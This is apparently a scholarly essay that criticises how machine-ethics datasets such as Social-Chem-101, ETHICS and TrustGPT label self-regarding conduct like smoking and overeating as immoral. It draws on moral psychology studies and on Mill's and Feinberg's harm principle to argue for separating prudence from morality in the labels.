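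Allowing only two verdicts makes matters worse. "Not clearly wrong" covers conduct that is admirable, conduct that is merely allowed, and conduct that is foolish but nobody else's concern. An annotator who thinks the smoker is imprudent but has done nothing wrong can't record that view, and must either judge his conduct wrong or group him with people who have done nothing foolish. A clearer definition of "wrong" would make "not clearly wrong" the correct answer for the smoker, but his imprudence would still go unrecorded because annotators have no option for it.

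The evidence that ETHICS condemns self-regarding conduct is weaker than for Social-Chem-101. Hendrycks and colleagues asked writers for something clearly wrong, which probably steered them towards actions with victims. In their error analysis, they discuss a kicked dog, a demand that a woman have her ovaries sterilised, and the conversion of human bodies into paperclips. They had English-speaking annotators in India relabel the commonsense test set, and the majority label matched the original for 93.9% of items. They suspect that idioms and misunderstandings caused many of the remaining differences. Agreement would probably have been lower if a large share of the items had concerned drink, diet or thrift, where customs differ.

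One of the longer items comes closer to the disputed groups. An engineer has been out of work for more than a year and lives on money from his family. He pretends to have found a job, leaves home every morning and spends the day in a library, mostly applying for work. The dataset labels him as clearly in the wrong, probably because he deceives his wife, family and friends. But a voter who just disapproved of unemployed men would have cast the same vote, and we cannot tell from the vote count how many did.

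### Pleasantness, traits and excuses

The other parts of ETHICS put different questions to annotators, and some of these are a better fit for self-regarding conduct. In the well-being part, which Hendrycks and colleagues call utilitarianism, a model learns a function U that gives each scenario a number. For a pair in which annotators found *s*₁ more pleasant than *s*₂, training tries to make this quantity small:

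−log σ(U(*s*₁) − U(*s*₂)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

The quantity shrinks as U(*s*₁) rises above U(*s*₂), so in the pair about eating an apple or a laundry capsule, the model learns to give the apple the higher number. Only the difference between the numbers matters, so adding 100 to all of them would change nothing. The scale has no point below which a scenario counts as wrong, and anyone turning the scores into moral verdicts would have to choose one without help from the annotators.

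Hendrycks and colleagues specified whose experience counts. In one question from the qualifying test for writers, a mother checks on her teenage son, who needs better grades, and finds him either studying or playing a video game. They included a note telling workers to rank the scenarios by how pleasant they are for the mother. The son's laziness therefore affects the ranking only by disappointing her. If workers had been told to rank the scenarios by how pleasant they are for the son, the video game might well have ranked first.

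That example also shows why pleasantness only partly measures what is good for a person. In another test question, about a visit to the dentist, every ranking offered puts having a small cavity filled below the bare statement that the narrator had an appointment. Having the cavity filled is prudent, but it hurts. Hendrycks and colleagues told writers to also count things like solving a problem or finishing a novel as pleasant, but long-term health would still count only if the person in the scenario felt its effects. A cigarette could easily rank above an evening of craving one. The label on the laundry capsule is prudential in a loose sense, but for many smoking items this task would favor the imprudent choice.

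In the virtue part, workers wrote scenarios that illustrate a character trait, and other workers supplied traits that did not fit. A model has to predict whether a given trait fits the scenario. The traits in the published examples include "prudent". The instructions told writers not to use giveaway words such as "lazy" or "carelessly" in the scenario itself, which suggests that Hendrycks and colleagues expected such traits to come up. An annotator can agree that a man who spends all day on the sofa is lazy without deciding whether laziness is immoral. The list of traits also includes "awkward" and "shy", which hardly anyone regards as moral failings. A later user would merge bad with wrong by sorting the traits into good and bad and then treating every bad one as a wrong.

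Self-regarding matters can also enter the part on duties, where workers wrote requests together with good and bad excuses. In one example from the instructions, the request is "Could you take a shower?" Having just had a bath counts as a reasonable excuse, but wearing deodorant does not. Washing is mostly a person's own business, but annotators judged only whether an excuse was good enough to refuse the request.

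ETHICS has separate tasks for pleasantness, character and wrongness, each with its own question. Anyone who reuses the data needs to keep each question with its answers.

### From "bad" to "immoral" in Moral Stories

*Moral Stories* takes its norms from Social-Chem-101, so a writer could receive "It's bad to smoke". The story might then be about a woman who wants to relax after work, and who goes for a walk in one version and has a cigarette in the other. The second version is labelled "immoral" because smoking breaks the norm. The writer needs to understand only what the norm discourages, and no step requires anyone to decide whether smoking is immoral.

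How often this happens depends on which norms the writers received. If the researchers allowed only rules in the morality category, they would exclude rules that workers had marked only as advice. They would still include rules marked as both, and prudential rules that a worker had mistakenly marked as morality.

Fitzgerald reports that *Moral Stories* raised a classifier's accuracy from 84% to 92% by showing it the norm along with the action, which makes sense because the norm determines which action counts as immoral. Adding the situation and the consequences raised accuracy to 99%. Fitzgerald then replaced norms with misleading ones, in some cases by reversing the judgement, and accuracy fell only to 98.8%. In a story about smoking, for example, the classifier could be told that smoking is fine and still answer "immoral". Fitzgerald counts this as success, since he wanted to know whether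 a classifier could ignore a bad norm. This stability is less desirable when the original norm was only advice, because correcting the norm would not correct the verdict.

### From "you shouldn't" to "it's wrong" in TrustGPT

The clearest case of this merging is *TrustGPT* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for large language models. It tested eight models for toxic language, bias and agreement with human values, using rules from Social-Chem-101. To measure agreement with values, it used two fields from the dataset, the action and the judgement in the worker's own words, such as "It's good". It did not use the category assigned to each rule.

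Workers had worded their judgements in dozens of ways, so Huang and colleagues mapped the most frequent phrases onto three labels. "You shouldn't", "it's wrong", "it's not okay" and "it's rude" all became "it's bad". "You should" and "it's expected" became "it's good", and phrases like "it's normal" and "it's understandable" became "it's okay". When they tested the models, they kept "it's good" and "it's okay" as possible answers but replaced "it's bad" with "it's wrong".

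Huang and colleagues may not have tested the Social-Chem-101 rule "You shouldn't smoke weed", but it illustrates the problem. "You shouldn't" becomes "it's bad", which then becomes "it's wrong", so a model given the action "smoking weed" must answer "it's wrong" to be correct. The worker who wrote the rule may have been thinking of the law, health or a drug test at work. The same two steps also turn bad manners into wrong conduct. The change from "bad" to "wrong" is probably an oversight, since Huang and colleagues use the two words for the same class in different parts of the paper.

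The evaluation allows for some disagreement by scoring answers in two ways. Hard accuracy counts only exact matches. Soft accuracy also accepts "it's okay" where the label is "it's good" or "it's wrong", because reasonable people may differ about an action when they do not know the context. If smoking weed is labelled "it's wrong", a model that answers "it's okay" fails on the hard measure and passes on the soft one. The same is true if the action is cruel, so the soft measure does not separate prudence from morality.

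In another test, Huang and colleagues asked models for a toxic remark about an action labelled good and a benign remark about an action labelled bad. They counted refusals as a sign of agreement with human values. This makes some sense for malicious acts. But if the action is self-regarding, such as smoking, a model would score better by refusing to say anything benign about the smoker than by saying something friendly. The worker who labelled the action bad may have meant only that smoking is unhealthy.

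### How far the words themselves are to blame

Huang and colleagues' published mapping shows that they discarded distinctions. It does not show how many prudential rules this affected, because "you shouldn't" also introduces many rules about harming other people. The commonsense part of ETHICS clearly lacks an option for "unwise", although few of its known items are self-regarding. The lack of such an option explains less in Social-Chem-101, where workers had no level for "unwise" on the judgement scale but could use the Advice category.

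Ambiguous wording is the hardest cause to measure. The definition of "bad" shows that workers could have meant different things by it, but not how often they did. To find out, researchers would have to ask workers what they meant, and neither Forbes and colleagues nor Hendrycks and colleagues describe doing so. The best indirect evidence is that researchers in the field use moral terms loosely themselves. *Values, Ethics, Morals?* (Vida, Simon and Lauscher, 2023) reviewed 92 papers on morality in language technology, and 61 of them (66.3%) did not define the moral terms they used. Some used "moral" and "ethics" interchangeably, or treated "morality" as a synonym of "value". Only 26 mention any theory or concept from moral philosophy, whereas 59 mention moral psychology.

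Vida and colleagues went through the papers in four rounds for these counts, and two hired annotators answered questions about 25 of the papers. Their agreement with the original analysis was 0.707 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The review does not cover "bad" or "should not", or count how many papers confuse imprudence with wrongdoing. Still, if researchers do not say what they mean by "moral", their annotators are unlikely to apply the word consistently.

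In their review, Vida and colleagues also identify an ambiguity between describing a judgement and making one. They list the papers on Social-Chem-101 and ETHICS among those that claim to describe people's moral views but end up making moral judgements, because the papers' models give verdicts on situations that no annotator has seen. "Most people here frown on smoking" is a description that a survey could show to be false, whereas "Smoking is bad", as a model's answer to a new question, is a judgement. The words "frowned upon" in the definition of "bad" make it easy to move from one to the other. This matters a great deal for self-regarding conduct, since many people will report that their neighbours disapprove of smoking and add that it is none of their neighbours' business.

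Defining terms more carefully might not be enough to separate prudence from morality. Vida and colleagues' overview of the branches of ethics includes both "principles of a good life for all" and the criteria of right action in the subject matter of normative ethics. An annotator who followed that definition could put smoking and stealing under the same heading.

The easiest repair for Social-Chem-101 would be to restore the category field. How well this would work depends on how reliable individual annotators were, and a later study gives some reason for caution. In *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) compared eleven language models with answers that annotators gave when Forbes and colleagues built the dataset, between November 2019 and May 2020. They used a subset of 400 rules, for which 100 annotators had supplied 50 answers per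 rule, each estimating what share of people would probably agree with it. Agreement among the annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was −0.032, which is no better than chance. The models agreed with one another slightly more, with an alpha between 0.109 and 0.155 depending on the prompt.

Part of the reason may be that most of the rules are widely accepted. If nearly every rule belongs near the top of the scale, the differences between rules are small, and alpha can be low even when annotators' answers are fairly close. The question is also hard because annotators have to guess what millions of other people think. Whatever the reason, two annotators could easily give different answers for the same rule. To compare the models with people, Galarnyk and colleagues used the most common human answer to each rule, and they acknowledge that this hides the variation. If 26 annotators chose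 "over 90%" and 24 chose "about 50%", only the first answer would be used.

Outside this subset, most rules had a single annotator, so there is usually no majority label. Galarnyk and colleagues did not examine the category field, and it may be more reliable than the agreement estimates imply. If it is not, a filter based on it would remove some moral rules and keep some dietary advice, depending on how one annotator happened to classify each rule.

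## What ordinary people count as a moral matter

A label can accurately record people's moral beliefs even if those beliefs are mistaken. Social-Chem-101, for example, covers the norms of English-speaking North Americans. If most of them believe that smoking when no one else is around is morally wrong, the label "wrong" correctly describes their opinion.

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied what people count as a moral matter, and their results seem to conflict. Children of three or four distinguish rules about other people's welfare from rules about their own safety. Yet adults judge people morally for what they eat and how hard they work.

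### Moral, conventional, personal and prudential matters

Much of the research on acts and rules belongs to social domain theory, which grew out of the psychologist Elliot Turiel's work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Turiel and his collaborators found that young children react very differently to one child hitting another than to someone wearing pyjamas to school. He concluded that people sort social events into separate domains, and he defined the moral domain by justice, rights and welfare in people's dealings with each other.

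Researchers use criterion questions to find out how a person classifies an act. They ask whether it would still be wrong if there were no rule against it or if someone in authority allowed it, whether it would be wrong somewhere else, and whether other people may regulate it. *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction* draws on more than 100 studies of preschoolers' moral judgement. Three-year-olds say that hitting is wrong both at home and at school, even if a teacher permits it, but they accept calling a teacher by first name if the teacher agrees.

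Larry Nucci, who worked with Turiel, added the personal domain, which covers acts whose consequences fall mainly on the person who does them. *Moral Judgment Among Chinese Urban and Rural Students* gives choosing friends and entertainment as examples, and reports that adolescents widen this domain between late primary school and high school. Marie Tisak and Turiel argued in 1984 that acts that hurt the person doing them form a further domain, the prudential. The table shows the typical answers for each domain.

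| Domain | Example | Wrong without a rule? | Wrong elsewhere? | May others regulate it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | Hitting another child | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conventional | Calling a teacher by their first name | No | Only where there is a similar rule | Yes |
| Personal | Choosing a friend | No | No | No |
| Prudential | Touching a hot plate | Yes, in the sense of unwise | Yes, in the same sense | A parent may stop a child, but stopping an adult is harder to justify |

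The first two questions separate morality from convention, but not from prudence. A hot plate burns people in every country, whatever the rules. Someone who says that smoking would be "wrong" even if everybody allowed it may therefore mean only that cigarettes would still cause cancer. To tell moral judgments from prudential ones, a researcher has to ask why the act is wrong or who may interfere.

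*What drives opposition to suicide?* (Landy and Shah, 2022) cites Tisak and Turiel for the view that people consider prudential violations wrong because they harm the person who commits them. It also cites a 1991 study by Nucci, Nancy Guerra and John Lee, in which people who did not use drugs treated recreational drug use as a prudential matter. The Social-Chem-101 rule "You shouldn't smoke weed" concerns similar conduct. If even non-users object mainly to what the drug does to the user, the label "morally wrong" misrepresents their view. Users might go further and regard drug use as their own business.

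Age may also affect how people hear such a rule. *Preschoolers but not adults treat instrumental norms as imperatives* compares norms for practical tasks with prudential and moral norms. The finding in its title is that small children, unlike adults, take instructions for a task as commands rather than as advice for anyone who wants the result. The Social-Chem-101 workers wrote as if for a five-year-old, who may not make this distinction well.

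Domain theory's classic experiments used clear examples such as hitting, so they show that people can distinguish the domains, but not that everyone puts a disputed act in the same one. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* gives the example of abortion, which some people see as a private decision and others, often for religious reasons, as a moral transgression.

### Harmless acts in three cities

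In *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) tested whether people condemn acts that offend them but hurt nobody. They interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia and the Brazilian cities of Porto Alegre and Recife. In each city they recruited 30 adults and 30 children of high socioeconomic status, and the same numbers of low status. The high-status adults were university students, and the children were between 10 and 12.

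The adults heard five stories of this kind. A woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans the bathroom with it. A son breaks a promise to his dying mother to visit her grave every week. A family eats its dog after a car kills it. A brother and sister kiss passionately in secret. A man has sex with a dead chicken before cooking it. After each story, the interviewers asked whether the act was wrong and why, whether it hurt anyone, whether seeing it would bother the listener, and whether somebody should stop or punish the person. Finally, they described one country where people often do this and another where they never do, and asked whether both customs were fine or one was "bad or wrong".

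In 87% of cases, adults named no victim other than the people who performed the act. By their own account, then, most of the acts were self-regarding, but many adults still condemned them. The figures below are average percentages across the five stories.

| Adults | Wrong in any way | Should be stopped or punished | Wrong in other countries too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, low status | 91 | 63 | 70 |
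| Recife, high status | 63 | 35 | 26 |
| Porto Alegre, low status | 78 | 57 | 64 |
| Porto Alegre, high status | 59 | 34 | 29 |
| Philadelphia, low status | 85 | 63 | 63 |
| Philadelphia, high status | 40 | 19 | 14 |

Social class made more difference than country, as Haidt stressed in a later summary. Students in Recife were closer to students in Philadelphia than to poorer people in their own city. The class difference remained when Haidt and colleagues counted only the cases in which a person said that the act hurt nobody but that seeing it would bother them. In the groups that mostly condemned the acts, whether people were bothered matched their verdict on the act in other countries more often (70% of the time) than whether they saw harm in it (56%). In the permissive groups, whether they saw harm matched the verdict more often (66% against 55%).

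These comparisons don't isolate class as well as the table suggests. All the high-status Philadelphians were white and all the low-status ones were Black, and interviewers found the high-status adults on a university walkway and the low-status adults outside a McDonald's. The differences between classes could be due to religion, education or several other things. Still, the results make it hard to argue that all Americans limit morality to harm and rights.

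Most of the stories are not about diet or laziness, but one is about overeating. The Philadelphia school board refused to let public school children hear the story about the siblings, so Haidt and colleagues gave the 30 low-status children there a substitute. In it, a 12-year-old boy eats sweets until he is full, makes himself vomit and goes back to eat more. Nobody sees him and he does not feel bad about it. Of these children, 80% said that somebody should stop or punish him, and 73% said that the practice would be wrong in another country too. Only 17% said the same about breaking a school's uniform rule, so the children were not condemning everything they heard about.

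The questions that separate morality from convention do not show whether children moralise gluttony in this case, because a child with purely prudential concerns could give the same answers. Vomiting in order to eat more is unhealthy everywhere, so such a child could say yes when asked whether the custom was "bad or wrong" in another country. The child could also say yes to the question about stopping him, because adults often stop children from hurting themselves.

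People who condemn an act may believe it has a victim even when a researcher sees it as self-regarding. Haidt and colleagues describe a dispute about earlier research in the Indian town of Bhubaneswar, where people disapproved of widows eating fish. Americans saw an arbitrary dietary rule, but local people believed that fish would arouse a widow's sexual appetite and lead her to offend her dead husband's spirit. If one accepts that belief, a widow who eats fish harms someone else.

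### Smoking, food and effort

Attitudes to the same act can also change within one country. In *Moralization and Becoming a Vegetarian*, Rozin (1997) uses "moralization" for the process by which a morally neutral activity becomes a moral matter, and calls the American view of cigarettes the clearest example at the time. He argues that moralised views provoke stronger emotions, pass more easily from parents to children and attract government support. This could explain why workers in 2019 and 2020 wrote "It's bad to smoke" without giving a reason.

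*When Health Becomes a Moral Issue*, published by Psychology in Action, reports that the perception of harm was a powerful cause of moralisation across a series of studies. This finding doesn't tell us whether Americans condemn a smoker who is alone. Someone who came to see smoking as wrong because of its effect on bystanders may still call it wrong when there are none, out of habit or because the question doesn't say that the smoker is alone.

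Quiles, Kinnunen and Bybee (2002), in *Aspects of Guilt and Self-Reported Substance Use in Adolescence*, claim that most Americans tend to see the use of addictive substances as immoral rather than as a risky personal preference. They offer this as background to a study of college students' guilt and past drug use, which did not survey Americans in general. Opinion may be milder elsewhere. *Does Moralization Motivate Smokers to Quit?* compares smokers in the United States and Denmark, and treats Denmark as lenient about smoking.

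Judgements about food give better evidence that people moralise self-regarding conduct. In *Moral overtones of food*, Stein and Nemeroff (1995) asked participants to judge people from descriptions that included what they ate. The Spokesman-Review reported that some of these people ate fruit, salad and chicken, while others ate steak, doughnuts and double-fudge sundaes. Both groups ran or played tennis, were in good shape and had exactly average height and weight, so participants had no reason to think the doughnuts were doing harm. They still saw the doughnut eaters as less fit, and the food also affected their moral judgements.

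Stein and Nemeroff concluded that a generally poor impression of the doughnut eaters did not fully explain the moral judgements. They attributed the judgements to a Puritan ethic, which favours self-discipline over indulgence, and to the idea that "you are what you eat". The participant's sex and the sex of the person described did not change the effect. But Stein and Nemeroff studied judgements of people, and a participant could think slightly less of a doughnut eater's character without believing that eating a doughnut breaks a moral requirement.

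Research on effort raises the same issue about laziness. Celniker (2022) proposed that people value displays of effort largely because they moralise effort, even when it produces little. Roth, in *Is it Worth the Hustle?*, repeated one of the experiments in Germany and Mexico and also found that people who put more effort into a task seem more moral, even if the result is no better. Roth's study was a registered report, meaning that reviewers approved the plan before seeing any results, which makes it harder to report only the analyses that worked. Fillon (2025) recommended the finished study for the review service that had assessed it.

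This is good evidence that effort affects moral reputation in more than one country, but it is weaker evidence for the label "lazy is wrong". Roth presents judging character as something people need to do to make social decisions, and a hard worker may well be a more reliable colleague or friend. If that is why people admire effort, they are inferring how someone will treat others. A man who spends his free days on the sofa gives them less evidence of that. An experiment could show that people rate him as less moral than a keen gardener without showing that they think he does anything wrong.

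### Suicide and purity

Suicide is the extreme case of harm to oneself. Rottman, Kelemen and Young (2014), in *Tainting the soul*, recruited 174 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, where many dataset annotators also work. Each participant read eight invented obituaries. The two groups' obituaries differed only in the cause of death, which was suicide for one group and homicide for the other. Participants rated moral wrongness from 1 to 7, and the average was 4.90 for suicide and 6.83 for homicide. The question used the words "morally wrong", so this is clearer evidence of moral condemnation than a label of "bad". Opinions varied widely, though, and the average for suicide was not far above the midpoint of 4.

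Participants also rated how much harm each death had caused and whether it had tainted the person's soul. Rottman and colleagues used a regression to estimate what each rating predicted while the other stayed fixed. Only the taint ratings predicted how wrong people thought suicide was, and only the harm ratings predicted how wrong they thought homicide was. In the second study, taint ratings still predicted condemnation of suicide among nonreligious liberals.

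The regression explains why some people condemn suicide more than others, not why they condemn it at all. Participants in both groups rated the deaths as far more harmful than impure. If nearly everyone agrees that suicide does great harm, harm cannot explain much of their disagreement, even if it is the main reason people object. The psychologist Kurt Gray argued that the first paper understated the role of harm. Rottman and colleagues replied that, across six studies, concerns about purity far outweighed concerns about harm. But the evidence was correlational, and the British Psychological Society noted in its account of the research that all the participants were American and that a causal role for purity remained unproven.

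Landy and Shah asked 183 American undergraduates to judge 15 versions of a case on a scale from −7 ("the wrong thing to do") to 7 ("the right thing to do"). The standard case averaged around −5. When the man had no family or friends to grieve for him, the average rose from −5.08 to −4.33, so harm to others seems to matter, but only a little. The average rose from −5.07 to −2.07 when he had a painful, untreatable illness instead of good health. Seven of the ten changes they tested made a significant difference, and none by itself raised the average to neutral.

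They then combined all seven considerations in one case and reversed all seven in a comparison case, with 97 Mechanical Turk workers taking part across the two conditions. The average rating was 0.40 for the first case, not significantly different from neutral, and −1.69 for the second, much milder than the students' ratings of the standard case. The two studies differed in design as well as in participants, but the gap is a reason not to treat one group's ratings as public opinion.

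Landy and Shah also review experiments that count against the purity explanation. Kollareth and Russell (2018) found that harm to oneself did not generally cause more disgust than harm to others, and that both American and Indian participants considered it less wrong. Landy and Shah's own test of the explanation failed, because participants thought that suicide tainted the soul of a man with a criminal past more rather than less. Their scale is also limited, because people describe both terrible mistakes and immoral acts as "the wrong thing to do", and Landy and Shah themselves treat harm to the self as a possible prudential objection. Participants who strongly opposed suicide may have meant that the man should have lived for his own sake.

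### Judging an act and judging a person

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the researchers asked different questions. Domain theorists usually ask whether an act or a rule depends on authority and who may enforce it. The researchers who studied food and effort asked participants what they thought of a person. Someone can consistently believe that a lazy man has a poor character and that nobody has the right to make him work.

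A single label of "wrong" or "not wrong" would hide differences that Haidt and colleagues found in responses to the harmless stories. In 14% of responses, the person said that the act was wrong everywhere but that nobody should stop or punish it. In 43%, the person said both that it was wrong everywhere and that someone should stop or punish it, and in 31% the person said neither. In the remaining 12%, the person wanted someone to intervene but thought that the act could be fine elsewhere.

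The distinction between judging acts and judging people does not explain all moral condemnation of victimless conduct, because participants in the suicide research judged acts and still condemned them, as did most of the poorer adults in Haidt and colleagues' interviews. Some ordinary people do consider victimless conduct immoral, and domain theorists cannot dismiss all of them as confused about harm. But the strongest evidence of this concerns incest, corpses and death. For smoking, diet and idleness, the experiments show moral disapproval of a kind of person more clearly than a belief that the act is morally wrong.

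Even mild disapproval of character may matter. *Separate and unequal* cites earlier findings that moral traits count for more in our impressions of people than sociability does. If workers think of a smoker or an idler as having a weak character while they write a rule, this may affect their choice of words, though none of these experiments tested how people write rules.

### What a few workers' labels can represent

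The question on a typical annotation form is closest to Haidt and colleagues' first question, whether the act is wrong in any way. The Philadelphia students said yes for 40% of the harmless stories. When asked about other countries, the same students condemned only 14%. A dataset built from their answers to the first question would greatly overstate how much they regarded as universally wrong, even though none of them had made a mistake.

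The choice of workers matters at least as much, as the four-out-of-five rule in ETHICS illustrates. Suppose that a share *p* of the available workers would call a particular act wrong, and that they answer independently. The probability that at least four of five call it wrong is

5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

The act would enter the dataset as wrong about 9% of the time with *p* = 0.40, the figure for the Philadelphia students, and about 84% of the time with *p* = 0.85, the figure for the poorer adults in the same city. Both values of *p* are averages for odd stories told some decades ago, and ETHICS called for acts that were "clearly" wrong, so the percentages are not estimates for any real item. But they show that a strict agreement rule can turn a difference between two groups into nearly opposite labels.

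A Social-Chem-101 label on "smoking alone" usually comes from one person. It is decent evidence that some Americans disapprove, but it cannot show that most do. Even labels from a large, representative group of workers would not show whether they thought the smoker immoral, weak or merely unwise.

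## The harm principle and how it would relabel the items

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that a majority has no authority over conduct that concerns only the agent, and that its opinion of such conduct is as likely to be wrong as right. So a survey showing that most people condemn solitary smoking would not have settled for him whether it is immoral. People who want to stop calling smoking, idleness or extravagance immoral often start from his argument. But Mill was mainly asking when people may interfere with each other, and labelling a sentence does not interfere with anyone. Relabelling the items therefore needs a further premise about what morality covers, which Mill supplied but defended less fully.

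### Mill's case against interference

Mill complained that people had no agreed test for deciding when to interfere with somebody. They mostly went by what they liked and disliked, and mistook their feelings for reasons. He worried about public opinion as much as the law, because disapproval reaches further into everyday life and is harder to escape. He therefore proposed the harm principle as a single rule for both. It says that people may use power over an adult against his will only to prevent harm to others. The adult's own good, "either physical or moral", is not a sufficient reason.

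Mill did not rest this on abstract rights. He appealed to utility in a broad sense that includes people's lasting interest in their own development, so his reasons are mostly about what tends to happen when people interfere. He gives most of them in the fourth chapter of *On Liberty*:

1. An adult has more at stake in his own well-being than anyone else has, except perhaps those who are strongly attached to him.
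2. He knows his own feelings and circumstances far better than other people do.
3. Anyone who overrules him has to rely on general presumptions, which may be false, or may be true of most people but not of him.
4. When a majority regulates conduct that affects its own members, it is judging its own interests. When it regulates conduct that affects only the agent, it is at best judging what is good for somebody else, and often just enforcing its tastes.
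5. People have an interest in running their own lives, so constraint has a cost even when it prevents a bad choice.

Mill concludes that the mistakes a person makes against advice do less damage than letting others constrain him for his own good.

The second premise is the easiest to attack. A smoker knows how much he enjoys a cigarette after work, but a doctor probably knows more about the smoker's risk of lung cancer. Mill can reply that the risk is only part of what matters, and that the smoker is still the better judge of what the pleasure is worth to him. This reply is weaker if the smoker wishes he could stop.

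Mill considered the fourth premise his strongest argument. He imagined a mainly Muslim country whose majority wants to ban pork because they sincerely find it disgusting and believe that God forbids it. Mill pointed out that a ban would not be religious persecution, since no religion requires anyone to eat pork. He thought the only good objection was that the public has no business with what a person eats. Annotators who condemn somebody's diet resemble this majority, because their agreement may reflect only a shared taste. The premise is less convincing for an act like eating laundry detergent, which would fit into hardly anyone's plan of life.

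Mill applied the principle only to adults. He also excluded societies he called backward, which few of his defenders would do today. The exclusion of children matters for the rules that Forbes and colleagues asked workers to write as if for a five-year-old, since Mill thought other people should protect young children from their own actions.

### From interference to immorality

The harm principle does not determine which acts are immoral. A religious person can believe both that gluttony is a sin and that nobody may punish or shame a glutton for it. Mill said that people should be free to live as they like even if others think their conduct "foolish, perverse, or wrong". Accepting the harm principle therefore does not require changing any label.

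In the fourth chapter, Mill lists faults such as rashness, living beyond one's means, giving in to hurtful indulgences and preferring animal pleasures to those of feeling and intellect. These are close to the disputed items on risk, money and diet. He calls them "not properly immoralities" and adds that they do not amount to wickedness however far a person takes them. He does count cruelty, malice, envy and the love of domineering over others as moral vices. If Mill is right, even severe overeating should not be labelled "wrong" unless it breaches a duty to somebody else.

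Mill's link between wrongness and punishment in *Utilitarianism* partly supports this claim. The harm principle rules out punishing self-regarding conduct by law or opinion, which leaves conscience. In the opening chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill says that conscience should protect other people's interests when society cannot practicably hold someone to account. If that is its only role, self-regarding conduct escapes all three kinds of punishment. But Mill does not show that conscience has no other role, and many people feel guilty about wasting their own lives. The claim about immorality is therefore less secure than the harm principle, and we can accept the principle without it.

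Mill thought we should care when other people act foolishly. In his view, we may advise an idle or drunken man, urge him to change and press our opinion on him even when he doesn't want it. We may think him a fool and feel distaste or, in extreme cases, contempt. We may avoid his company, as long as we don't make a show of it. We may also warn others against him if his influence is bad, and do optional favours for other people instead of him, unless those favours would help him improve.

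Mill admits that a man whom everyone avoids may "suffer very severe penalties", but insists that they must follow naturally from his faults and that nobody may inflict them as punishment. The man may not care whether people are punishing him or just choosing their friends, but Mill thinks the difference shows in how we feel and act. We may pity or dislike someone who is ruining his own life, but we don't resent him, and we would rather help him avoid the consequences than add to them. If he had robbed somebody, we would think he ought to suffer for it. This gives us a fairly practical way to interpret a judgement of "bad". Annotators who want a heavy drinker to recover, and don't want him to suffer for his drinking, are probably not judging him immoral in Mill's sense.

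### Feinberg's definition of harm

If every loss to another person counted as harm, the harm principle would protect very little. Mill discusses this problem in the fifth chapter of *On Liberty*, using the example of a competitive examination. Whoever does best causes other candidates to lose, but Mill argues that the losers have no right to be spared the disappointment. He thinks society should step in only if the winner used fraud, treachery or force.

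The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg turned this into a definition in *Harm to Others* (1984), the first of his four volumes on the moral limits of the criminal law. He observed that "harm" can mean a setback to someone's interests or a wrong done to someone, and argued that the harm principle should use the overlap:

A harms B if and only if A sets back B's interests and, in doing so, wrongs B.

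B's interests are the things B has a stake in, such as health, property and reputation. A wrongs B by violating B's rights without a justification or excuse. The disappointed candidate has suffered a setback but has not been wronged. Someone who secretly borrows a neighbour's ladder and returns it undamaged may have wronged the neighbour without setting back her interests. A thief usually both wrongs the victim and sets back the victim's interests. Only the theft is a clear case of harm in Feinberg's sense, but an annotator could reasonably label the borrowing wrong too. For moral labels, whether an act wrongs somebody matters more than whether it does measurable damage.

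Consent can remove the wrong in an act even when the act still sets back the person's interests. Feinberg relied on the legal maxim *volenti non fit injuria*, which means that a person who consents to something is not wronged by it. A boxer with a broken nose is injured, but his opponent has not wronged him if both kept to the rules. Mill similarly included conduct that affects others in the region of liberty, provided that their consent is "free, voluntary, and undeceived".

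The maxim implies that an adult who understands the dangers of smoking and freely chooses to smoke does not wrong himself, because he has consented to the effects on himself. If the smoke reaches nobody else, he does not wrong anyone. To conclude that he has done nothing wrong, we must also assume that every wrong act wrongs somebody, and Feinberg did not assume that. In *Harmless Wrongdoing* (1988), he allowed that some things may be evil even though nobody has a grievance about them, but argued that this is hardly ever a good enough reason for a criminal law. His work therefore supports Mill's position on punishment, but does not reliably support the claim that self-regarding faults are never immoral.

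Consent also has limits. A passenger who agrees to sit in a smoky car cannot agree on behalf of the baby in the back seat. Mill held that even an adult's agreement to become a slave should not bind him, because it would end the freedom that gives us a reason to respect his choices. He added that this reasoning applies much more widely, so consent may not fully justify choices that lead to addiction.

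### Whether any act affects only the agent

In *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873), the lawyer James Fitzjames Stephen attacked Mill's division of conduct into acts that concern only ourselves and acts that concern others. He compared it to dividing acts into those that happen in time and those that happen in space. Every act happens in both, he argued, just as everything we do affects, or may affect, both ourselves and other people.

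Mill accepted that a man who ruins his health or wastes his money may hurt his relatives and, to a lesser degree, society at large. But he argued that such conduct becomes a moral matter only when it violates "a distinct and assignable obligation", meaning a definite duty to particular people or to the public. A father who drinks away the money for his children's food deserves condemnation for failing to feed them. Mill says he would be just as guilty if he had let them go hungry by putting the money into an excellent investment. Similarly, nobody should punish a person simply for being drunk, but a policeman who is drunk on duty has failed in a job he undertook.

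This is a good reply to Stephen because it depends on what people owe each other, not on whether an act has effects. But we then need an account of those obligations before we can apply the harm principle. Someone who believes that every citizen owes the country a productive life will think an idle heir is breaking a duty. Mill would answer that society has no right to demand this, and his critics may reasonably ask him to justify that answer.

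Stephen also proposed a different test, under which compulsion is bad if its aim is bad, if it is unlikely to work, or if its drawbacks are too great. He saw no reason to rule out compulsion for self-regarding vices. This is awkward for Mill, who was also a utilitarian. His best answer is that the public judges these matters so badly in other people's lives that a firm rule does better. Even if Stephen is right and we may sometimes stop people from smoking, the usefulness of preventing an act does not make the act wrong.

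### Families, health costs and bad examples

Mill also considers harm to families that isn't financial. He argues that a man whose drinking makes his family miserable deserves reproach for being unkind to them, but would deserve it just as much for an innocent habit that hurt them equally. The man is blameworthy for disregarding their feelings, unless he has an adequate justification. The rule "It's bad to smoke" doesn't mention a family, so this argument does not support it.

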